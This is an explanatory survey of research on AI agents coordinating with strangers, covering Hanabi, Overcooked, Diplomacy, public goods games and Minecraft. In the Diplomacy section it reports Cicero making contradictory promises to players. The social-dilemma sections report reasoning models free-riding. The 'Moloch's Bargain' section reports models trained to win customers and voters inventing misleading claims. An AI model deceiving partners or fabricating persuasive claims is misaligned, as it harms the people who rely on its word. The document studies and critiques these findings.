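Two agents can fail to work together even when neither would gain by defecting. Suppose two people who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and each gets 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers all look alike, neither person has a reason to prefer one, so they will match about one time in ten.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, consider what happens if one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. Two strangers should now both pull that lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. They then score 0.9 every time, whereas if they chose at random among the other nine, they would match one time in nine and average 0.11.

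Self-play instead settles on a lever by chance. If two copies of an agent happen to pull the fourth lever slightly more often than the others, each scores more by pulling it, so both pull it more until they always choose it and score a perfect 1. In another training run, the same thing might happen with the seventh lever. An agent from the first pair would then score nothing with an agent from the second. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, agents trained by self-play scored 1 with their training partners and failed completely with agents from other runs.

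Always pulling the fourth lever is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works because everyone involved makes it, like driving on the left. The reward leads partners to agree on a convention, but it doesn't favour one that a stranger would guess.

People usually have more clues than the agents in this game. Someone who has lost a friend in New York City and can't phone them might try a famous landmark, expecting the friend to think of it too. Hu and colleagues deliberately rule out such clues. An agent trained only by self-play wouldn't have them anyway, because it doesn't know which places people find obvious.

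### Private codes in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, makes arbitrary choices useless during training. Before each training game, a program randomly relabels anything that could be swapped without changing the game, and does so differently for each player. One player's fourth lever might be the other's seventh. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest

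E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a relabelling and E_φ is the average over all possible ones. An agent that always pulls "the fourth lever" now matches its partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its identity, because swapping it with another would change the payoffs. Agents trained with Other-Play learned to pull it, and scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

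This method works with a stranger only if the stranger reasons in the same way. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road, and ask which training method the firms should agree on if they can't agree on anything more specific. They argue that no other method would give better results. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and sets out the problem more rigorously.

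The cooperative card game Hanabi is a much harder test. Players lay down cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can't see their own cards, so they rely on hints from their partner, who can use a turn to point out all the cards of one colour or number in their hand. Three mistakes end the game. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and then tested them in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

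| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by each of the four methods scored about 24 with their training partners, so the methods would look equally good if that were the only test. The agents trained by ordinary self-play had developed private codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but another agent took that hint as an instruction to play the second card.

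For Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours, so an agent can't give red a special meaning. But it can still use a hint about *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one agent did. That may be why the extra task, in which an agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard, helped more than Other-Play did on its own. The task encourages the agent to base its moves on what its cards are.

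Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent from earlier research. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three mistakes ended the game early in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

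The improvement is large for such a small study, but both agents scored far lower with people than with other agents. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Good cross-play scores are weak evidence that an agent will work well with people, because agents trained by the same method are still much more alike than an agent and a person. Hu and colleagues also mention an earlier program, written by hand to play well with people, that averaged about 15 points with them. Other-Play did about as well without a hand-written strategy.

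### Sharing a kitchen

A chess opponent's mistakes make it easier for AlphaZero to win, but in a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. Suppose one plan earns a team 8 points if the partner does its part and 1 point if it doesn't, while a safer plan always earns 5. An agent that has only worked with a perfect partner will choose the first plan, and may end up with 1 point when it works with a person.

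Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test whether agents trained by self-play can cooperate with people. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The chefs can get in each other's way, or both fetch a dish when the pot needs onions.

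The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of three that practised with one another, and some with a model that imitated recorded human play. The first two kinds did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with a separate model of human play. Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents that had practised with the imitation model scored significantly higher with people than either of the other kinds.

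The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so if a person started filling the bottom pot, they stood waiting for soup from the top one. In another kitchen, where the chefs had to walk around a central counter, the agents moved as if everyone would go in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The differences between agents were smaller with real people than with the model of human play. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the model couldn't do. The researchers also excluded 41 games, many of them by people who seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance.

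### Unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar situations?

The agents' trouble in the kitchen may come partly from unfamiliar situations, and less from conventions than it seems. If a person leaves a plate on a counter where the agent has never encountered one, the agent may not respond sensibly, even if their strategies are compatible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that putting plates on several counters was enough to make some of Carroll and colleagues' agents stand in a corner, or pick up an onion and put it down over and over.

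To separate the two explanations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each of the same five kitchens. They then trained ten more that began each game partway through, in situations taken from games between different agents. These agents still trained only with themselves, so they could not agree on conventions with one another.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, in cross-play | Varied starting situations, in cross-play |
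|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, even ordinary self-play agents worked well with strangers. In the others, training agents in more varied situations recovered most of the lost points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination.

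Their conclusion fits some kitchens better than others. In Coordination Ring, where the chefs have to choose a direction around the counter, the varied training also raised the agents' scores with themselves, to 269, and narrowed the gap between those scores and their cross-play scores from 118 points to 71. Clashing conventions could easily explain the remaining gap, since two chefs who go in opposite directions will run into each other however many situations they have practised.

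If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, agents need broader practice, as they did in CoinRun, but if the problem is clashing conventions, they need to recognise and adopt their partner's. Gessler and colleagues built a new version of Overcooked for the second problem, in which a chef may have to learn the recipe from the other's actions. Other-Play helped in some kitchens, but every method they tried had trouble when the partners had to work out a way of communicating during the game.

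### Practising with beginners

A developer can also give an agent more varied artificial partners instead of recording people. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, starts by training 32 agents separately in self-play, so they develop different conventions. The method keeps three copies of each agent, saved before training, when it had reached about half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them.

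The beginners turned out to matter a great deal. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game with different test partners, none of which had been in the training pool:

| Test partner | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| A model that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

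An agent that had practised only with experts was almost useless with a partner that couldn't cook. Practising with more partners also helped, up to a point. When agents were paired with the model that imitates people, the average rose from 8.4 soups with a training pool based on four self-play agents to 10.6 with one based on 32. Using 128 raised it hardly any further.

Strouse and colleagues then asked 114 people to each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, within a population, or alongside an imitation model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with an imitation model. One participant noticed that some partners moved out of the way while others got stuck until the participant moved.

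Carroll and colleagues had concluded that agents should learn from human behaviour, but this result suggests they may not need to. The comparison put human data at a slight disadvantage, though. Strouse and colleagues' imitation models learned from five recorded games per kitchen, shared between the model used for training and the one used for testing, while Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17. A better model of people might have narrowed the difference.

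Training a population of agents together didn't give the same benefit. The partners have to differ, and agents that practise with one another tend to converge on the same conventions, so adding more of them doesn't guarantee variety. Hu and colleagues had also tried a population of agents in Hanabi, without getting good cross-play scores.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a set of agents whose conventions work badly together, so that a new agent could practise with all of them. In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the new agent was the only one of four tested to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was only just statistically significant.

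A varied pool can still leave out something people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every trained agent in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learns to make onion soup, because that earns the most. A person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup anyway, but the agent spoils it because it is still pursuing the reward from its training. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that Fictitious Co-Play depends on a reward that matches how people approach the task.

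### New partners in new kitchens

Agents in nearly all of these studies met their new partners in a kitchen they had trained in. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent in many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of working together. Jha and colleagues later tried this and found that self-play across many kitchens improved coordination with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

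Zhang and colleagues combined it with a varied pool of partners. They trained each partner in many kitchens and kept copies from different stages of training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The final agent also had to predict what would happen next, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's moves.

They first tried their method on a simple task in which two agents have to meet at one of two locations. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play both failed when the locations moved, much as the CoinRun agents failed when the coin moved. Self-play with varied locations still worked when the locations moved but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the locations were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method.

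In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The agents from the combined method scored highest, and people rated them the most adaptable and least frustrating. These agents had never seen the two kitchens, while agents from four of the other five methods had trained in them. In 100 other new kitchens, agents that had trained in only one kitchen were useless even with one another.

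That's a substantial improvement on the agents of 2019, but a narrow one, because every kitchen had the same ingredients, controls and goal, and both partners always shared that goal.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe and compete for territory. Players can seldom advance without another's support, so they have to form alliances, which they can break at any time. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe this as "a mix of teamwork and betrayal" in *No Press Diplomacy*. Much of the AI research uses the "no-press" version, where players can't send messages and have to show their intentions through their moves.

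*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, where players have nobody to form an alliance with. In the full seven-player game, one DORA agent did no better than average against six agents built on records of human play. One of those human-style agents lost by a wide margin when it played against six DORA agents.

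DORA had apparently learned to play well among copies of itself. Its way of playing was so different from people's that it did poorly among agents that imitated people, and those agents did poorly among copies of DORA. The test didn't include human players, so it doesn't show directly how DORA would have done against them.

Ideal self-play leads to an unexploitable strategy in a game like Go. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that self-play alone doesn't guarantee good results with people in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. For example, an agent that learned to communicate entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

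Researchers therefore added human data. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained an agent to imitate human players and had it look one step ahead before choosing its moves. It ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. Researchers returned to self-play for the 2022 agent, Diplodocus, but penalised it for straying from the moves people tend to make. In a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts, two versions finished first and third in the ratings. Self-play made the agents better players, and the human data kept their play recognisable to the people they had to work with.

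Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, played the full game with messages. It combined a language model trained on human conversations with a planning system similar to that of Diplodocus. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. People had to negotiate with it, so its results are much stronger evidence of working with strangers than a win at capture the flag.

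Cicero's honesty is more doubtful. Meta described Cicero as largely honest and designed its messages to match the moves it was planning when it sent them. But it could change its plans afterwards, and Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues found a more serious problem in the published games. As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone did so. Diplomacy allows lying, and human players often lie. Still, Cicero was rewarded for doing well in the game rather than for keeping its word, so its skill at making alliances is little evidence of whether a partner could trust it.

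### Tests with strangers

Melting Pot tests how well agents do with unfamiliar partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, observe that other agents are part of any one agent's environment. Researchers can therefore create a new test by training new partners instead of designing a new game. Leibo and colleagues created more than 80 tests this way, including social dilemmas and tasks in which agents have to share resources or divide up work. The tests revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that weren't apparent from scores in training.

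The Concordia contest did something similar for language models. Contestants built agents to take part in situations played out in ordinary language, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to join a collective effort. The agents had to find opportunities for mutual gain with partners they hadn't met (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*).

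Language models have an advantage over DORA because they learned from human writing and already share many human conventions, including English. But Smith and colleagues found that the language-model agents they studied still fell well short of cooperating dependably in new situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

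## How do language models trained on scored tasks behave in groups?

The Concordia agents had particular trouble persuading others and enforcing norms. Both are hardest in groups whose members want different things. Researchers have tested language models both in such groups and in groups with one shared goal, and the results were very different.

### Keep or contribute

The public goods game is a social dilemma that economists use to study groups of people. Suppose four players each have 100 points, and each can either keep them or put them all into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing. Each point given returns 2 points to the group but only 0.5 to the giver. These are one player's earnings:

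| Other players who contribute | If the player contributes | If the player keeps the points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
| One | 100 | 150 |
| Two | 150 | 200 |
| Three | 200 | 250 |

A player always earns 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. But if all four players keep their points, each finishes with 100, when they could each have had 200. Economists use the term "free-rider" for a player who takes a share of the pot without contributing.

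The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is more than 1 but less than the number of players. If the organiser multiplied the pot by 5, a player would get back 1.25 points for each point contributed, so even a selfish player would contribute.

### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write out a long working before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make them better at it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four of them with models from the same companies that answer directly. (For Claude, they used one model with its extended thinking switched off and then on.) Each model played a single round of the four-player game 100 times:

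| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

Models contributed less with reasoning in all four pairs, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude contributed nearly every time with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 seldom contributed even without it.

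Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds, using every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures appear to be the whole group's gain compared with keeping all its points, and the maximum possible gain is 4,000.

In groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. Over the rounds, o1 contributed more and GPT-4o less, until the group was contributing less than half the time. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it shared in what GPT-4o contributed. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall, which eventually reduced o1's earnings too.

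Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish. In one test, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. In another, it had watched one player take points from a third. In both, it could pay 6 points to take 30 away from the offender. These are the numbers of times the models punished, out of 100:

| Models | When the model was the victim | When someone else was the victim |
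|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 13, then 4 | 98, then 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Thinking | 100, then 74 | 100, then 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 90, then 79 | 95, then 100 |

The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less in both tests. DeepSeek-R1 punished less on its own behalf but slightly more on behalf of others, and Claude with extended thinking followed the same pattern. R1's behaviour is hard to call selfish. Although it never contributed to the pot, it always paid to punish an offence against a stranger, in a one-off game where doing so could not benefit it.

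### A group with punishments and rewards

In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally among them. If all seven agents joined one group, each token an agent contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to that agent.

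In one of the groups, each member also received 20 extra tokens to reward or punish other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. If everyone joined this group, kept the extra tokens and contributed all their others, each would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
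|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

All but the first four models use extended reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders. This describes the two o1 models well, but o3-mini only partly. Its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, and at medium effort it never gave 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each, because more runs would have cost too much. The seven agents in a run react to one another, so a single run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

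Contributing more doesn't always leave a group better off. Agents running o3-mini at high effort gave more than those at lower effort but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed. They probably lost tokens by punishing each other, since each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total.

The experiment copied an earlier one with people, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The people punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models rewarded more often.

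The agents also explained their choices. After choosing the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". Llama wrote that contributing would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But contributing lowers Llama's own payoff unless other agents' rewards make up the loss, because it gets back only about a quarter of what it gives. So some cooperation by models without extended reasoning may come from misunderstanding the payoffs rather than concern for the group.

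### Newer models

Newer models don't consistently free-ride more than older ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, cooperated in 54.4% of rounds, while the older GPT-4o cooperated in 42.9%. Claude's rate hardly changed between versions 3.5 and 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models had to explain every decision and the older ones did not.

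The three newest models tested, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, responded strongly to how their partners played. They cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with a generous partner and 17.7% with one that cooperated only enough to keep them cooperating. They differed most in the final round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With generous partners in that round, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, but not otherwise.

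De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they copied a partner's defection. The newer ones always cooperated. They evidently understood the payoffs better, which makes their choices in the prisoner's dilemma easier to interpret.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than the model's size or reasoning ability. Turning on extended thinking made little difference in the two models tested both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate went from 39.8% to 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's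 went from 28.5% to 26.5%.

Cooperation rates also moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, which should not have happened if better reasoning always made models less cooperative.

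Some of Affonso's comparisons are not entirely fair because the models faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played one another. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on how often its partners cooperate. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

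How much a model cooperates can depend heavily on the set-up, so its cooperation rate in one game is a poor guide to how it will behave in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, but Affonso measured its cooperation rate at 19.9%. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the same model contributed almost every time in a public goods game, however many past rounds it could see. Llama 4 Scout contributed 100% of the time when it could see no past rounds and about 70% when it could see 80.

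### Did training for rewards make them selfish?

Some reasoning models trained to earn rewards take points in ways that leave others worse off, but it's uncertain whether the training caused this. Li and Shirado suggest that the models may have inherited a tendency to treat situations as zero-sum, because reasoning techniques draw partly on programs built to beat people at poker. They say this possibility needs further study. Developers also use these techniques for mathematics problems, where nobody loses when the model succeeds.

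One of Li and Shirado's experiments shows that reasoning before choosing can make a model less cooperative, even without extra training. They had GPT-4o break the public goods problem into steps before it chose, and its contributions fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with 15. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced contributions sharply. In one trial, the last step it wrote for itself was to ensure its self-interest, which the instructions had not mentioned.

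The comparisons between o1 and GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of training for rewards either. Li and Shirado assume that the paired models share foundations in data and algorithms, but OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their older and newer models also differ in training data, size, safety training and the use of human feedback. Comparing one model with extended thinking on and off avoids these differences, but it can't show the effect of training, which is the same in both settings.

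A proper test would train a copy of a model on automatically marked mathematics problems, then give the original and the copy the same social dilemmas. None of these studies did that. The earlier finding that reinforcement learning made language models greedier came from training on social dilemmas where greed earned more reward, so it does not show that rewarding correct mathematics answers has the same effect.

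The models may also have treated the game as an exam question. Li and Shirado gave them the payoffs, told them everything else was uncertain and asked which option they would choose. They didn't explain what the points were worth or whether anyone would really lose them. The textbook answer is to keep the points, and a model trained to give correct answers might choose it without being inclined to cheat a real partner. Even in the ten-round version, Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that the game would continue, so the models had little reason to give up points early to encourage cooperation later.

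A selfish player and one looking for the textbook answer would usually make the same moves, so the moves alone can't distinguish them, but changing the game's description might. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put their game into a story and changed some of the payoffs, o1-mini still tended to defect. This is some evidence that o1-mini, at least, was not looking for the textbook answer. But Li and Shirado cite studies in which models became more cooperative when their instructions specified social goals, which suggests that part of the free-riding comes from models filling in a goal that the prompt left out.

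A model that treats a real negotiation as a puzzle about maximising its own points will take advantage of the other players, and the reason it does so may not matter much to them. The reason does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions could fix a misreading of the task but might not be enough to fix a learned preference.

### Trained to win over an audience

Unlike the studies of free-riding, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared models before and after training. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, win votes for political candidates and attract attention on social media. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

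In the sales task, a model read a product description and wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose one. Training then adjusted the model to reduce

L = −log π(m* | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, and m* is the pitch most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the winning pitch. Each tᵢ is one customer's comments, and the second term falls as the model gets better at predicting them. El and Zou tried λ = 0, which ignores the comments, and λ = 1.

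The formula doesn't account for whether a pitch is true. The customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win them over as easily as a real one. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new products, and on the same number of new candidates and news articles. GPT-4o looked for false or misleading claims by comparing each message with its source, and human raters checked the accuracy of this method. These are the results with the customers' comments included in training:

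| Task and model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts, where they became less common. El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist language in the election messages and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts.

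The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where the number of misleading posts nearly tripled. The sales results are much weaker, with increases of about four pitches out of 1,024 for Qwen and three for Llama. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and got similar answers, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

The paper's headline figures are also easy to misread. It reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but according to its tables, the gain came from Llama and the rise from Qwen. The percentages are relative to low starting rates, so the 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

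People responded much as the simulated customers did. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's. This makes it more likely that a company could improve its sales this way, though El and Zou tested only one model and one task with people.

Since both versions started from the same model, the training must have caused any real change in honesty. It's less clear whether the pursuit of customers caused it. Qwen's misleading pitches increased even though its win rate hardly changed, so some of the change might come from training a model on its own writing. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate these two possible causes.

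### Four agents and one dragon

Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and building things, and players can finish it by killing the Ender Dragon. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents had done this together in 27 hours and 14 minutes. All four ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon model. They controlled their characters by writing 2,783 short programs. They exchanged 229 chat messages, and their characters died 605 times.

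Nobody assigned the agents roles. Ten minutes after the start, an agent called janesick proposed in the chat how to divide the work. Within a minute, another agent, auratian, suggested a different plan, and the team soon started work. One agent gathered food, one mined diamonds, one made tools and one prepared the portal to the next part of the game.

The agents also helped one another recover from mistakes. When auratian drowned carrying all twelve items needed to open the dragon's portal, the team had a few minutes to retrieve the items before they vanished. Two agents sent a teammate the exact location and the deadline, and it recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes left. Another time, one second after its character burned to death, janesick announced that it was returning with a valuable powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

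Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* mentions that the agents shared tips and lessons, but leaves out that they had been instructed to do some of this. They were told to keep notes in a memory shared by the team, build reusable tools and report their actions honestly. They were also told that they were a team of four and that the players should decide how to divide the work. The agents still had to work out what to record, who should do what and when to help. One of them found a fault in a crafting command 19 minutes into the run, and a fix for it later appeared in 655 programs written by all four.

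This was a team game, so an agent lost nothing by giving away its food or going back for a teammate's belongings. The agents were also copies of one model rather than strangers. The run is strong evidence of coordination over a long task, but it does not test whether the agents would share if each had its own score.

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, so nobody knows how often such a team would succeed. They used the Easy setting, on which monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The software gave the agents exact information about their surroundings, including blocks hidden behind rock, and planned their walking routes. Gemini had also learned a lot about Minecraft in training. Even with these advantages, 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the final area took the team nearly 14 hours.

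It is also unclear how much the teamwork helped, because Faldor and colleagues did not run a single agent under the same conditions. They cite a community project in which a Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon alone in September, on the harder Normal setting. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, while the Gemini team had to write its own programs.

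## Does this training build the abilities that institutions need?

The four agents that beat Minecraft made up their own division of labour, and none gained by ignoring it. Joining an existing institution is harder, because its rules are already in force and may not be written down. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone starting work at a care home. The new employee has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people queue for snacks. They learn most of this by watching others and noticing their disapproval, and a care robot would have to do the same.

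### What members have to do

Members of an institution have to work out its unwritten rules and change their behaviour when others object. They also have to object when others break the rules, because people may stop following a rule that nobody enforces. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who helped create NormGym, puts these abilities at the centre of her account of normative competence. A competent agent notices a sanction, works out which behaviour caused it, and adjusts how it behaves and how it sanctions others.

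Sanctioning also has local rules. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) calls them metanorms and notes that they vary substantially between societies. A remark taken as a friendly reminder in one office might be taken as an insult in another.

Members of an institution must also recognise authority. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) mention medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but private individuals had to enforce them. Icelanders needed to know whose word counted as law and be willing to act on it.

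Finally, members have to keep their commitments. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) criticizes agents built on language models for usually having no explicit mechanism for this. Older multi-agent systems recorded an agent's goals and commitments separately, so a program could check its actions against them. They also used different message types for requests that sound alike in English. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has their AI assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant should look up the time if it has it, and should not contact the visitor and explain who wants to know. The older systems could mark this difference in the message, while a language model has to infer it from context.

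### Why a fixed reward isn't enough

Suppose a café has three doors, and the regulars object to anyone who leaves by the wrong one. An agent gets 10 points for leaving and loses 20 if someone objects. If it trains only in this café, it will learn which door to use, but the habit may be wrong elsewhere.

Now suppose the agent trains in many cafés, and each door is the correct one in a third of them. If it ignores the other customers, its average reward for leaving by any door is

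10 − 20 × 2/3 = −3.3

It would do better to stay inside forever. An agent that first watches which door the regulars use can earn the full 10 points in every café. So a reward can encourage an agent to learn local rules only if the rules vary during training and the agent can observe evidence of them. Similarly, the agents in Weis and colleagues' study of the Prisoner's Dilemma learned to work out what kind of partner they had because their partners varied and nobody told the agents which kind they were facing.

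Developers could instead collect examples of good behaviour and reward an agent for matching them. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that the examples may be out of date. For example, one research group trained a model on children's stories, which can preserve ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned.

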